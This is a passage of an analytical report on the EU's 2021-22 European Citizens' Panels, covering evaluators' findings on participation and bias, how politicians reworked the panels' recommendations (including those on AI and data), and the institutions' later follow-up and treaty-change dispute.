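Jones and colleagues surveyed members after every weekend and interviewed 37 ordinary members, 17 ambassadors, 12 facilitators and moderators, and two of the contractors. Their observers also followed randomly allocated subgroups through whole weekends and timed who spoke. They covered 16 of the 60 subgroups at the first weekend and 12 of the 60 at each of the others.

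| | First weekend (Strasbourg) | Second weekend (online) | Third weekend (host cities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed subgroups in which at least one member never took part | 6 of 16 | 9 of 12 | not reported |
| Members who agreed that everyone could express their view | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| Members who felt that their own views were ignored | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Members who agreed that they had enough time to weigh the evidence | 58% | 56% | 65% |
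| Survey responses | 344 | 381 | 662 |

The first two rows can both be true, because the survey asked whether people had the opportunity to speak, and someone may have the opportunity without taking it. A subgroup also counted as having a silent member if just one person out of a dozen said nothing, so as few as nine people could account for the online result. With only 12 subgroups observed, the real share with a silent member at the online weekend could have been anywhere from about half to more than nine in ten.

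Only about half of the members answered the first two surveys, and those who said little in the discussions may have been less likely to answer. This is hardly a concern for the third survey, because the organisers set aside time for it during the weekend and 95 per cent of members replied. Of those, 95 per cent said they felt respected during the discussions, which was not guaranteed when Swedes and Romanians were debating the welfare state together.

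However, members could feel respected without having influence over the text. In 6 of the 12 subgroups observed at the third weekend, outspoken individuals largely drove the recommendations. Facilitators would ask whether everyone agreed and, if nobody answered after some encouragement and a few attempts, treat the matter as settled. Members sometimes agreed hastily because they wanted to add details just as time ran out. A recommendation formally drafted by about a dozen people could therefore be mainly the work of two or three.

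The observers give several reasons for the silence. Facilitators had to chair the discussion, type the notes and watch the translations, so they could easily miss someone who had not spoken. The organisers added note-takers at the third weekend, which helped. Online, some facilitators also found it hard to see who had a hand up. Their styles varied too, with one taking up 59 per cent of the speaking time in an online subgroup and another only 29 per cent. Some members stayed quiet because of technical problems or because they thought they did not know enough.

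Lack of knowledge seems to have mattered more for some subjects than for others. In most of the observed subgroups, members weighed arguments for and against their drafts, but they did so more on a European army or social security than on digitalisation. The evaluators think people could relate to the first two more easily. They give no count, so this is only an impression, but it is relevant to anyone who wants citizens to rule on AI models.

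One subgroup got past this difficulty during a discussion of data protection at the third weekend. The facilitator and the other members asked an elderly woman how the subject looked from her point of view, and her answer led to a more refined and inclusive recommendation. Her experience was useful evidence about how a policy would affect people like her, but it would not have helped the subgroup decide whether an encryption system was secure.

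### Breadth, haste, bias and late-night sorting

The most common criticism was that the panels covered too much. The advisory group in Bertelsmann Stiftung's report says members knew too little about such vast themes and tended to exchange "random points instead of informed and thought-through opinions". Jones and colleagues reply that a broad scope suited a conference on the whole future of Europe, and that dividing each subject among subgroups was a reasonable way to handle it. They still recommend a narrower scope for future panels.

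Critics also objected to the pace. At the online weekend, members listened to two hours of consecutive talks, took a one-hour break and then had to use what they had heard. The organisers responded to early complaints by bringing in more experts, shortening the plenary meetings and giving the subgroups more time. Facilitators who spoke to the evaluators wanted shorter days and two extra weekends.

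In their evaluation, Jones and colleagues write that members had "ample time to weigh the evidence presented", but also that three weekends did not allow the deep deliberation that the topics deserved. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if members had time to consider the evidence they were given but were not given enough of it. The evaluators do not blame the designers, who had no control over the timetable. They also warn that extra weekends would make it harder to recruit a broad range of people.

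The complaint about pro-EU framing is harder to answer. The panels opened in the European Parliament, where leading EU politicians welcomed the members. Guy Verhofstadt, a member of the Parliament and one of the Conference's three co-chairs, hosted Panel 1. One member told the evaluators that some experts ended their talks with a "personal pro-European message" that influenced the subgroups. Most of the experts were academics or practitioners in European policy, and members did not hear directly from the farmers, businesses or migrant workers affected by those policies. Members were also given guidance that their recommendations should preferably explain why EU-wide action was necessary. A subgroup could still say that it wanted the EU to do less, but the format did not encourage this.

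The organisers had told experts to give an impartial account, and Jones and colleagues found that most did. The observers saw no significant case of a facilitator pushing a subgroup towards a conclusion. The evaluators consider the Parliament a reasonable venue, given the topic, the sponsors and the cost, but advise future organisers to consider a neutral one. This suggests that the bias in the rooms was fairly mild. But the members were already more favourable to the EU than the general public, so even mild encouragement in the same direction was unhelpful.

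Staff also had considerable influence between meetings, when they grouped similar ideas, often late at night and without members present. They often had only machine translations to go by, and the evaluators saw them misunderstand some ideas they had taken out of context. Jones and colleagues call the grouping a reasonable response to the shortage of time and note that the organisers explained it to the members. They recommend that future panels sort ideas in public where possible, with human translators and the facilitators who heard the original discussion.

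Members could sometimes challenge the result. Panel 2 could not decide by a show of hands whether to merge "gender equality" with "non-discrimination", so the organisers held an online vote, in which each option got about 45 votes. The close split over a heading suggests that the sorting involved choices on which members could disagree, most of which staff made without asking members.

### What a single narrow question would change

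The evaluators and the advisory group both recommend a more precise subject, and the panels the Commission has held since 2022 have each covered a single topic. If all 15 subgroups in Dublin had worked on one question, every member could have read the same briefing and questioned the same experts. Members would have spent all their time on the question they voted on, instead of working on about three of the 48 texts. Staff would have had fewer ideas to sort overnight. The organisers could have explained in a few pages what the EU was already doing in that field and what it had the power to do.

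Three weekends might then be enough if members can learn the subject in that time, though even a narrow question can be very difficult. Members should also be able to call a second round of experts once they know what they are missing, as Ireland's assembly did when it discussed abortion.

A narrower question would do much less to help the people who stayed silent. They would still need a facilitator who is free to notice them, and a highly technical question could make more people feel they have nothing to add. Translation errors could do more harm, because a wrong word is a nuisance in one of 48 pieces of advice but could change the result of a single binding decision. Such a panel would need human translators for its key texts.

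A narrow question would not remove the risk of bias either, and could increase it. The open agenda in Strasbourg at least let members raise subjects that the institutions had not thought of or would have preferred to avoid. Whoever writes a fixed question decides which answers are available. If the same institution also picks the experts and approves the fact-checkers' replies, it has more influence over the panel than the EU institutions had in 2021.

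## What did the panels recommend, and how did politicians change it?

The four panels adopted 178 recommendations between December 2021 and February 2022: 48 from Panel 1, 39 from Panel 2, 51 from Panel 3 and 40 from Panel 4. The Conference's final report prints the recommendations without their vote shares, so readers cannot tell from it which ones barely passed the 70 per cent threshold and which ones almost everybody backed.

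### From defibrillators to a European army

Panel 1 asked for minimum wages tied to the cost of living in each country, electronic devices that last about ten years instead of two, and English lessons in every primary school. It also wanted the EU to support assisted dying under set rules.

Panel 2 wanted legally binding EU-wide referendums in exceptional cases and a new attempt at a European constitution. It also proposed renaming EU institutions, because it thought the present names too easy to confuse. The European Council and the Council of the EU are different bodies, and the Council of Europe does not belong to the EU at all.

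Panel 3's recommendations included a gradual end to intensive animal farming, deposit schemes for all kinds of containers (including shampoo bottles), free dental care for children and people on low incomes, and defibrillators in public places. Panel 4 wanted to abolish most national vetoes, distribute asylum seekers among the member states under a binding treaty, and use any future EU army mainly for self-defence.

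Some recommendations were much more precise than others. Panel 3 named the treaty article that governments would have to amend to give the EU more power over health. Panel 2 recommended that politicians be "more responsible in representing the citizens", which was too vague for any institution to carry out or refuse.

The first two panels each rejected only three drafts under the 70 per cent threshold. Panel 3 rejected 13 of its 64, including limits on short flights and cruise ships. In Panel 1, 94 per cent of the drafts passed, which suggests most members trusted the subgroups that had written them.

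### Three recommendations on AI

Only three of the 178 recommendations mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

Panel 1's recommendation 46 asked for a law requiring social media companies to use machine-learning algorithms to show users how trustworthy a piece of information is, with links to fact-checked sources. Experts would check that the algorithms worked properly. The recommendation also called for a digital platform to rate the reliability of newspapers, television and radio.

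Panel 2 asked the EU, including its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to do more to protect people and organisations from security breaches and from criminals who use AI (recommendation 13). It also asked for better and more accessible AI translation so that Europeans could understand each other (recommendation 25).

None of the recommendations concerns advanced AI, the loss of human control over it, or catastrophes it might cause, unsurprisingly, since the panels finished nine months before the release of ChatGPT. But no recommendation mentions the AI Act either, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, five months before Panel 1 first met. Members treated AI as a tool that could help counter fake news and overcome language barriers, and that criminals could misuse. Their recommendations don't show which risks from frontier models Europeans would accept.

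The two panels also disagreed about rating the media. Panel 1 adopted its rating platform, while Panel 2 rejected an EU agency that would have scored news outlets for reliability. The proposals differed, since Panel 2's agency might eventually have gained the power to impose sanctions. But the questions were similar, and both groups were recruited in the same way in the same summer. If a panel's vote could keep an AI model off the market, its developer could reasonably ask whether another panel would have voted the same way.

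### Who sat in the Conference Plenary

In the Conference Plenary, politicians far outnumbered the panels' 80 ambassadors:

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| European Parliament | 108 |
| National parliaments | 108 |
| National governments (the Council) | 54 |
| European Commission | 3 |
| Ambassadors of the European panels | 80 |
| Representatives of national panels or events, one per country | 27 |
| President of the European Youth Forum | 1 |
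| The EU's two advisory committees, for regions and for economic and social groups | 36 |
| Regional and local politicians | 12 |
| Employers and trade unions | 12 |
| Civil society | 8 |
| Total | 449 |

The Plenary worked by consensus, but only four groups had to agree: the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments. The citizens could not block a proposal, but if they clearly disagreed with it, the final report had to record their view.

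Nine working groups, one for each subject of the Conference, did most of the drafting. Each had 12 members of the European Parliament (MEPs), 12 national parliamentarians and 6 government representatives, along with a few people from the smaller groups and the ambassadors from the relevant panel. Panel 1 covered three subjects, so if its 20 ambassadors split evenly, about seven of them sat with 24 parliamentarians in the group on digital transformation. The ambassadors had one advantage, which was that each group's spokesperson was a citizen. The spokesperson and the chair oversaw the drafts with help from the Common Secretariat.

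The timetable was tight, especially for Panel 1. Its members voted in Dublin on 27 February 2022, its ambassadors presented the results to the Plenary on 11 and 12 March, and the working groups held their last meetings by 8 April. On 23 April, less than a week before the Plenary's final session, the ambassadors met the other panel members online to explain what had happened to the recommendations and hear their reactions.

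### How 178 recommendations became 49 proposals

The working groups sorted the recommendations by subject, merged those that overlapped, and added ideas from their own debates and from the rest of the Conference. The 49 proposals each have an objective and a list of measures, with 326 measures in total. A measure could combine several recommendations, and the same recommendation could be used in more than one measure. Notes in the final report give the origin of most measures, so readers can check what happened to each recommendation.

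These notes cite 172 of the 178 recommendations. Five of the other six also appear in some form. For example, Panel 4's request for a budget to teach people how the EU works appears almost word for word in a proposal on transparency, but without credit. Only the recommendation on assisted dying is missing completely.

Politicians sometimes cited a recommendation but changed its content. In recommendation 21, Panel 4 asked governments to replace unanimity with qualified majority voting, which normally requires the support of 55 per cent of the countries with 65 per cent of the population. The only exceptions would be the admission of new member states and changes to the EU's fundamental principles. The working group on democracy kept this text, including both exceptions, almost word for word. The group on the EU's role in the world cited the same recommendation in support of a weaker measure,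 under which decisions, particularly on foreign policy, would "normally" need a qualified majority. The Plenary adopted both versions, so politicians could later quote the one they preferred.

Panel 3's recommendation to phase out intensive animal farming fared worse. Its members wanted common rules on the number of animals and the outdoor space they need, with money and training for farmers who changed their methods. The Plenary's measure calls for "reasoned breeding and meat production", clear labels and common norms for farming and transport. It keeps the idea of common rules but drops the phase-out, which was the point of the recommendation. In a related recommendation, Panel 3 had also argued that people needed to eat less meat. The proposals do promote a plant-based diet, but the note credits the website for that idea.

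The measure on "reasoned breeding" also shows the limits of counting citations, because it cites the recommendation it weakens. Jones and colleagues found in their evaluation that the Plenary had not wholly rejected any recommendation. That is nearly true by the count of citations, but the count is a poor measure of how much of what they asked for the panels got.

The final report credits the idea of lowering the voting age to 16 to the Belgian national panel, a group of 50 randomly selected people. None of the four European panels proposed it. Panel 2 had asked for a common voting age in European elections without saying what it should be. The Plenary watered down the Belgian panel's idea, saying only that it "should be discussed and considered" alongside better citizenship education. Because of where the idea came from, this change cannot show whether the Plenary rejected a European panel's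 recommendation.

Assisted dying is the real exception. Panel 1 adopted the recommendation, but it appears in none of the 49 proposals, and the final report does not explain why. The subject is sensitive and mainly a matter for national law, so politicians could easily have given a reason.

### What happened to the digital recommendations

The Plenary kept most of what the panels had said about AI, but made Panel 1's recommendation less strict. The panel had wanted a law requiring social media companies to use algorithms that rate information. The Plenary instead listed such algorithms as one example of the transparency measures companies might take. It also replaced the proposed media rating platform with general support for platforms that help people judge the news. The working group added that humans should keep ultimate control over decisions when using algorithms, whereas Panel 1 had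 only asked experts to monitor the algorithms.

Panel 2's recommendation on criminal uses of AI remained almost unchanged, with an added sentence about protecting privacy. The panel's recommendation on translation was also kept, and the working group added a clause on access for people with disabilities.

Four other measures mention AI or algorithms. One names AI as a strategic industry for Europe to develop, and it came from the French national panel. Another would make online platforms explain their algorithms and let users refuse them. Its note cites several recommendations from the Belgian panel and Panel 2's recommendation on disinformation, which had not mentioned algorithms. Of all the proposals, the remaining two measures come closest to regulating AI itself. One calls for human oversight of AI at work, and the other for safeguards against biased algorithms. Their notes cite only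 the working group's debates and, for the measure on bias, the website. Ambassadors took part in those debates, so a citizen may have suggested either idea, but no panel of 200 people had deliberated and voted on them.

On digital regulation more broadly, the panels had asked for a good deal:

| Recommendation | What the panel wanted | What the Plenary proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, no. 7 | Rules on remote working, and incentives to keep such jobs in the EU | The same, with a right to disconnect |
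| Panel 1, no. 17 | State ownership of internet infrastructure; internet access as a right | Internet access as a right; fair competition instead of state ownership |
| Panel 1, no. 39 | More EU powers over illegal content and cybercrime; similar punishments in every country | Much the same |
| Panel 1, no. 42 | Tougher enforcement of data protection against "data giants", including foreign ones | Much the same |
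| Panel 1, no. 43 | A new EU agency to define and punish intrusive online behaviour | EU guidelines, with existing authorities enforcing them |
| Panel 1, no. 44 | A mandatory data-protection certificate for websites | Encouragement for a certificate that would not overburden small firms |
| Panel 1, no. 45 | Plain-language texts on data protection; mandatory courses for people who work with data | Plain-language guidance; the "needed skills" for those people |
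| Panel 2, no. 7 | An EU licence for everyone who processes personal data, with yearly audits | Yearly audits and possible bans, but no licence |
| Panel 2, no. 8 | Stricter rules on children's data, including age verification | Stricter rules and a common age of consent, with no mention of age verification |
| Panel 2, no. 9 | Simple consent forms; easy withdrawal; no needless limits on service for people who refuse optional data use | Simple forms and easy withdrawal |
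| Panel 2, no. 28 | More fact-checking; penalties for spreading disinformation | More fact-checking, without the penalties |
| Panel 3, no. 41 | A voluntary European database of medical records | A European health data space with voluntary electronic records |

The panels' other digital recommendations mostly concerned training, better networks and help for people who cannot or do not want to go online. The Plenary readily accepted these, as well as stricter enforcement of existing law. When citizens asked for a new obligation or a new authority, such as a compulsory certificate or another EU agency, the Plenary usually did not go as far as they wanted.

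Of the 178 recommendations, the licence is the most relevant to frontier AI because it is the closest to an approval system. Panel 2 wanted to require anyone who processed personal data to get permission from the EU. They would lose it after two consecutive violations, or immediately after a serious one. The Plenary instead proposed applying the existing law in full and considering stronger enforcement "if necessary". It also suggested stricter fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's turnover, although that was already the top rate in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

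Politicians had good reason to be cautious about the licence. Every employer and every shop with a customer list processes personal data, so the recommendation, taken literally, would have required millions of licences. The panel did not limit the requirement to large companies or dangerous uses, or say who would examine applications. Its members were clearly willing to make companies ask permission, which matters to anyone who wants citizens involved in approving AI. But they did not work out how such a system would run in the short time they had for drafting.

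### Assemblies every 12 to 18 months

In recommendation 39 of the Conference on the Future of Europe's *European Citizens' Panel 2*, the panel also proposed that the EU hold a citizens' assembly every 12 to 18 months, under a binding law. Organisers would choose members at random, with criteria to make them representative, and offer incentives to take part. Members could not represent an organisation, and mandates would be limited. Experts would help where necessary.

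The text is ambiguous about how much power an assembly would have. It says that "decision-making will be in the hands of citizens" and that the EU must ensure politicians' commitment to what an assembly decides, but also that institutions must justify ignoring or rejecting its proposals. This rule would be pointless if the proposals were binding. The text most likely means that citizens, not experts, would decide what an assembly recommended, and that politicians would have to take the recommendations seriously and justify any refusal.

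The Plenary kept several parts of this recommendation. Its measure also calls for assemblies "on the basis of legally binding EU law", with random selection, incentives and expert support, and requires the institutions to give reasons if they do not take up the results. But it replaces the interval of 12 to 18 months with "periodically", which could mean every ten years, and omits both the sentence about decisions being in citizens' hands and the commitment from politicians. The working group added a passage saying that elected representatives take the political decisions and that the EU is founded on representative democracy.

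The added passage mostly spelled out what Panel 2's text already implied, since the members had accepted that institutions could say no. Losing the fixed interval mattered more, because a date in the law would have required the institutions to hold an assembly even if they did not want to hear from one.

Panel 2 also considered and turned down a more powerful alternative, a rotating body of about 100 people, with the same number from each country, that would meet whenever the EU had to decide something of major significance. Citizens would have determined which decisions counted, perhaps through a survey. A body that could be called on for particular decisions is closer to what approving AI models would require than an assembly every year or so. The panel did not endorse the draft because it fell short of the threshold, though it may still have had a majority, since the supporters' exact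 share is unknown.

The Plenary weakened another of Panel 2's requests for direct influence. The panel wanted EU-wide referendums to be legally binding, but the measure in the final report omits the words "legally binding".

### Whose proposals were they?

Most of the groups with seats in the Plenary got some of their own wishes into the proposals. The notes to the five proposals on democracy cite working-group amendments more than two dozen times. One measure would let national parliaments suggest EU laws. Another would make the committee that represents economic and social groups the "facilitator and guarantor" of citizens' panels, among other things. The committee of regions got a promise of a bigger role. The economic proposals include a "competitiveness check" on new EU policies, which, according to the notes, came from the Plenary's discussions and not from any panel.

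Even so, the panels' recommendations remained the main source in some areas. Of the 40 measures in the five digital proposals, 26 cite at least one recommendation from a European panel. Another two rely on national panels, and 12 cite only debates and the website.

Governments' influence is harder to trace. Their representatives had to be part of the consensus, so they could have blocked a proposal. But according to the final report, they did not comment on the substance and only "took note" of the citizens' recommendations. The notes identify amendments by number and rarely name who proposed them, so it is usually impossible to tell whether a minister, an MEP or someone else softened a text. Because they had not commented on the substance, governments could also say later that they had never endorsed the results.

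The sharpest dispute was over a measure saying that the European Parliament should decide on the EU's budget, as national parliaments do at home. The note beside it cites only the website, where, according to a summary of contributions, there were calls for the Parliament "to be granted fiscal powers". This was the only text that the citizens in the Plenary formally objected to. In their closing statement, they said that it came from neither the European nor the national panels and that the working group had not discussed it enough. They took no position on whether it was a good idea. The Council also objected, saying that the measure did not follow from a citizens' recommendation and so broke the agreed method.

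Other measures would strengthen the Parliament. One would let it propose laws, as the Commission does. Another would let voters influence the choice of Commission president, either through direct election or through a system in which each European party names a candidate before the European Parliament election. The working group also asked for a European Convention to change the treaties where necessary. None of these proposals came from the four European panels. The Belgian and French national panels had supported the right to propose laws, and the French panel had wanted voters to elect the Commission president directly. The note on the request for a Convention cites only a working-group amendment.

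The case against the MEPs is therefore strong on the budget and weaker elsewhere. The rules allowed the Plenary to use the website and the national panels, and MEPs were full members of it whose role was not limited to recording the citizens' views. On some points they also asked for less than the panels did. Panel 2 wanted Europeans eventually to vote only for parties with candidates from several countries, while the Plenary proposed to elect some MEPs that way and the rest in their own countries. Panels 2 and 3 had suggested changing the treaties to deal with unanimity and to give the EU more power over health. An MEP who wanted a new treaty for those purposes could fairly say that randomly selected citizens had asked for it, but could not say that about the Parliament's power over the budget.

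## What did the EU institutions do with the proposals?

Parliament, the Council and the Commission all responded by mid-June 2022, within six weeks of the closing ceremony. Parliament asked for a Convention to change the treaties. The Council preferred to begin with measures that needed no treaty change. The Commission published a list of more than 500 actions, most of which it had started or planned before the proposals arrived.

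### The Commission's 500 actions

The Commission set out its response on 17 June in *Putting Vision into Concrete Action* (2022). An annex took the Conference's nine subjects in turn and sorted the Commission's actions into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Already proposed or launched | European Green Deal, Digital Services Act, minimum wages directive |
| Draft laws that Parliament and the Council should adopt "without delay" | AI Act, migration pact, European health data space |
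| Planned | Liability rules for AI, Media Freedom Act, a right to repair |
| New areas to consider | Mental health, animal welfare labels, monitoring of the darknet |

The Commission promised to assess the proposals "without any re-interpretation or selection", but it organised the annex by its own actions rather than by the Conference's 326 measures. The annex had no group for measures that the Commission rejected or that needed treaty change. A panel member could therefore look up what the Commission was doing about health, but not which health measures it was ignoring.

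Of the actions the European Commission listed, 47 were in new areas, fewer than a tenth of the total, and it promised only to "consider" them. Some of the 47 continued existing work, such as stricter enforcement of data protection law. The list also included older initiatives such as the Green Deal, which dates from 2019, before the Conference began. The European Trade Union Confederation complained the same day, in *Citizens Deserve Better Than Commission's "Rehashed" COFEU Response* (2022), that the Commission did not seem to be taking the proposals very seriously.

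The unions were right that most of the list was old, but that was partly because the organisers had not told panel members what the EU was already doing. The Commission also had no reason to drop a law just because citizens agreed with it.

A year later, in *Follow-up of the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2023), the Commission made the much stronger claim that it had acted on "close to 95%" of the measures within its competence and in accordance with the treaties. It also said that 35 of its 43 new initiatives for 2023 followed up on the proposals, "either directly or indirectly".

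### The Council's other 95 per cent

The Council's General Secretariat, the civil service that works for the national governments, went through every measure and noted what the EU was already doing about it, whether the EU could do more, and on what legal basis. The assessment followed the Conference's own numbering, so a particular request was easier to trace in it than in the Commission's annex.

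In the first version, dated 10 June 2022, the Council's officials listed 18 changes that would require amending the treaties. Several came from the panels' boldest recommendations, including more EU power over health, EU-wide referendums, new names for the institutions and majority voting in the areas where governments most want to keep their vetoes. The list also included giving Parliament the right to propose laws and control the budget.

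The updated version of 30 November kept the same 18 items. The Council's General Secretariat concluded that the EU could carry out "nearly 95%" of the proposals and measures under the existing treaties. Subtracting 18 from 326 leaves 308, or 94.5 per cent. But some of the 18 items cover more than one measure, and the footnotes name 26 different measures. Subtracting 26 instead leaves 300, or 92 per cent.

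The difference is small, but any such percentage gives every measure equal weight, so helping consumers use products for longer counts as much as abolishing national vetoes. The Council's figure also describes what the EU could legally do, while the Commission's describes what it had supposedly done. Someone who heard both could easily think that two institutions had separately confirmed that nearly everything was finished.

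On 21 June 2022, ministers agreed to prioritise the measures that needed no treaty change. The French minister for European affairs, Clément Beaune, wanted to show citizens that many of these were "already being negotiated", according to Agence Europe's *Willingness of EU Council to implement proposals*. By November the Council was crediting itself with the minimum wages directive, stricter emissions standards for cars, and emergency rules on gas demand and energy prices, which governments would have needed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine even without the citizens' panels.

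### Parliament asks for a Convention

Parliament acted first, passing a resolution on 4 May 2022, five days before the Conference ended, that asked its constitutional committee to start the procedure for a Convention. On 9 June it requested the Convention, by 355 votes to 154 with 48 abstentions, and attached two treaty amendments. One would have let governments impose sanctions on other countries by qualified majority. The other would have let them use the treaties' "passerelle" (footbridge) clauses by qualified majority too. These clauses allow governments to switch a subject from unanimous to majority voting, but only if they all agree to the switch.

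Governments were already divided over changing the treaties. On 9 May, 13 of them (Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden) published a joint paper opposing "premature" attempts to do so. They argued that the EU had coped with the pandemic and the war under its existing rules, and that years of constitutional negotiation would distract it from what citizens wanted. Four days later, Germany, Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain replied that they were open in principle to changes that all governments defined together.

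The European Council can decide by simple majority, 14 of the 27 leaders, to examine a treaty amendment. With 13 governments opposed, all the other 14 would have had to vote in favour, including Hungary's. The 13 had not permanently ruled out treaty change, but a Convention was unlikely from the start. Even if one had met, a single government could still have blocked the result.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, nevertheless supported a Convention in her annual speech to Parliament on 14 September.

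### The citizens come back to Brussels

On 2 December 2022 the institutions invited panel members back to hear what had happened to their proposals. According to Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the panels, 530 people came.

The day went badly. *In EU Citizens' Panels, the institutions must not leave citizens behind* (European Policy Centre, 2022) reports that officials praised the Conference and gave percentages, while citizens wanted to know which proposals were in the Commission's programme and which were in the 5 per cent that would have to wait. Speakers took six or more questions at a time and left many unanswered. Some politicians used the questions to promote their own policies.

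The Council's General Secretariat had finished its updated list of the 18 treaty changes two days earlier, so someone on the stage could have read it out.

Margaritis Schinas, a vice-president of the Commission, gave another figure, saying that 80 per cent of the Conference's proposals were "crystallized in the budget framework". But the EU had adopted its seven-year budget in December 2020, five months before the Conference opened, so the budget cannot have been a response to the proposals.

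According to Missions Publiques, the Czech minister Mikuláš Bek, whose government then chaired the Council, told the citizens that some governments strongly favoured treaty change but most did not. He said all of them considered that winter the wrong time to debate it. Members of the European Parliament argued at the same event that treaty change was urgent.

Afterwards, 96 citizens wrote to the Commission and the Council. They complained that the Council was stalling and feared that the Commission was "cherry-picking" proposals. They asked for clear and honest information about progress. The European Policy Centre suggested a public list showing the status of every proposal, with reasons for any delay. Before the 2024 European elections, the Lifelong Learning Platform, a network of education groups, was still making a similar complaint, that the institutions' reports were vague about unmet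 goals.

### A request without an answer

Parliament adopted its full set of amendments on 22 November 2023 by only 291 votes to 274, with 44 abstentions. The margin had shrunk from 201 votes to 17. Members were now voting on a detailed text, 91 pages long in the EU's Official Journal, with more in it to object to.

In that resolution, the European Parliament (2023) proposed to give itself the right to introduce laws, to cut the Commission to 15 members and rename it the "European Executive", and to let governments decide many more subjects by qualified majority. The Union would share responsibility for public health and education with its member states and have sole responsibility for the environment. The body of the resolution contains one sentence on citizens' participation, a call to strengthen it "within the framework of representative democracy".

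Parliament also stated that "many" of the Conference's 326 measures were possible only with treaty change, whereas the Council had called the number "very limited". Parliament had more reason to want the number to be large, since several of the changes would increase its own power. The Council's list is the better guide to the number, so Parliament's case for treaty change depends on the importance of those few measures.

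The Council passed the amendments to the European Council on 18 December 2023. The European Council must consult Parliament and the Commission before deciding whether to examine them, but the treaty sets no deadline. In 2025, during Poland's Council presidency, Mathieu Bion of the news service Agence Europe described the request as "dead in the water" in *Work in EU Council on an internal reform of EU*.

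In April 2025 the Union of European Federalists, which campaigns for a federal Europe, petitioned Parliament to act on this. Parliament passed two relevant resolutions that autumn. In the first, *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025) of 22 October, Parliament recalled its earlier request for a Convention in the preamble, but in its demands it asked only for "one or more targeted Treaty amendments", alongside better use of the existing rules. The federalists' description of this resolution as a renewed call for a Convention is therefore generous. In the second, passed in November, Parliament urged the European Council to respond to the 2023 proposals.

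Parliament's constitutional committee backed the petition on 27 January 2026. Its *Opinion of the Committee on Constitutional Affairs (AFCO) on Petition No 0456/2025* (2026) confirmed that the European Council had taken no formal steps. The committee left open whether Parliament should go to court or use its power over the budget to pressure governments.

By then the Commission was concentrating on reform under the existing treaties. In its reply to the October resolution, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, it said it would focus on "what can already be done now" and on areas where broad agreement was emerging. Bion reports in *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties* that Commissioner Šefčovič told Parliament on 19 May 2026 that there was no need to wait for treaty change, because governments could use the passerelle clauses. If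 one government blocked a decision, a smaller group could go ahead without it, as had happened with a €90 billion loan to Ukraine.

This is a sensible way to speed up some decisions, and it could deliver part of what Panel 4 had asked for on subjects such as tax and sanctions. But governments must agree unanimously to use a passerelle clause, even though its purpose is to remove the need for unanimity. The Commission says governments did not take up its 2018 and 2019 proposals to use the clauses for foreign policy, tax, social policy, energy and climate. The clauses also cannot give the Union new powers over health or give Parliament the right to propose laws. Even if they are used, the 18 items on the Council's list will still need treaty change to be fully carried out.

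Parliament's petitions committee held a hearing on 23 June 2026 and kept the petition open. The European Council had still not replied to the amendments it had received two and a half years earlier. A Commission official told the committee that the leaders had to decide next, and that the Commission would give its opinion "if and when" they asked for it. The transcript appears in the Union of European Federalists' *European Parliament's PETI Committee Declares Open UEF Petition on Treaty Reform* (2026).

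Domènec Ruiz Devesa, the federalists' president, objected to the word "if". He argued that the leaders must ask for these opinions, and that their silence breaches both the treaty and the institutions' duty to cooperate sincerely. His point about consultation is reasonable, because the treaty requires it before the leaders decide, but the treaty sets no deadline, which makes a breach harder to prove. Parliament could formally call on the European Council to act and, if it got no answer within two months, take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Brando Benifei, a member of Parliament, suggested at the hearing that Parliament should not rule out legal action. But winning would only oblige the leaders to give an answer, which could be no.

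Gabriele Bischoff, who helped draft the amendments, told the hearing that they were based on the work of 800 randomly selected citizens. This is true of the amendments on vetoes and health, but not of the one that would let Parliament propose laws.

### Why "implemented" is hard to judge

Many of the examples in the Commission's 2023 document are marked "adopted" with a date, such as 22 March 2023 for rules on repairing goods. On those dates the Commission adopted its own proposals for new laws. Parliament and the Council still had to agree to them, and could change or reject them. A measure could therefore count as "implemented", and towards the 95 per cent, before anything had changed for consumers or companies.

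Some measures were also worded so generally that the Council's officials found it hard to say which legal basis they would need. A measure such as "promoting the digitalisation of European businesses" has no clear end point, and almost any law about computers could count towards it. The Commission matched that measure with rules on digital tools in company law.

Other matches are only partial. One measure called for all families to have equal family rights in every member state. The Commission cited its proposal that countries should recognise parenthood established elsewhere in the EU, which would help some families but fall far short of the measure. The Council's officials thought that the measure, read in full, might require every country to allow same-sex couples to marry and adopt, which would need treaty change.

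Finally, an institution can do exactly what a panel asked for reasons that have nothing to do with the panel. Three checks help to separate influence from coincidence. Was the measure already planned? Does the law do what was asked? Does the law, or the institution that proposed it, credit the citizens? Applied to three of the better-known examples, they give different results:

| | Already planned? | Does what was asked? | Credits the citizens? |
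|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, proposed in April 2021 | Not what the panels asked; partly what the Plenary asked | Not in the law, but Parliament did later |
| Minimum wages directive | Yes, proposed in October 2020 | Partly | Not in the proposal, which predates the Conference |
| Mental health strategy | Listed as new in June 2022 | Broadly, but it is not a law | Yes |

#### The AI Act

In their 2022 assessments, the Council's officials wrote that the AI Act and other digital laws "anticipate" many of the Conference's measures. The word is accurate because the Commission proposed the Act before any panel met. No panel asked for general rules on AI, and the two measures closest to the Act, on human oversight and biased algorithms, did not come from a panel.

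When Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, it still presented the law in its press release as a direct response to citizens' proposals from the Conference. The Conference may have encouraged members who already wanted strong safeguards. But the Act would almost certainly exist without the panels, and nobody has identified a clause that depends on them.

The Commission's example of follow-up on AI was a different law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The Commission matched the directive to a Conference measure on using "the potential of trustworthy and responsible use of artificial intelligence", but had been planning it before the Conference reported. It proposed the directive in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, which had counted as delivery in 2023, because it saw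 no prospect of agreement.

#### Minimum wages

Panel 1 wanted minimum wages tied to the cost of living in each country. The directive that the Council adopted in October 2022 requires countries with a legal minimum wage to take the cost of living into account when setting it. This is quite close to what the panel wanted, but the Commission had proposed the directive two years earlier, and the negotiators had settled most of the text by the time the citizens' proposals arrived. Parliament and the Council agreed on the directive within a month of the Conference's end.

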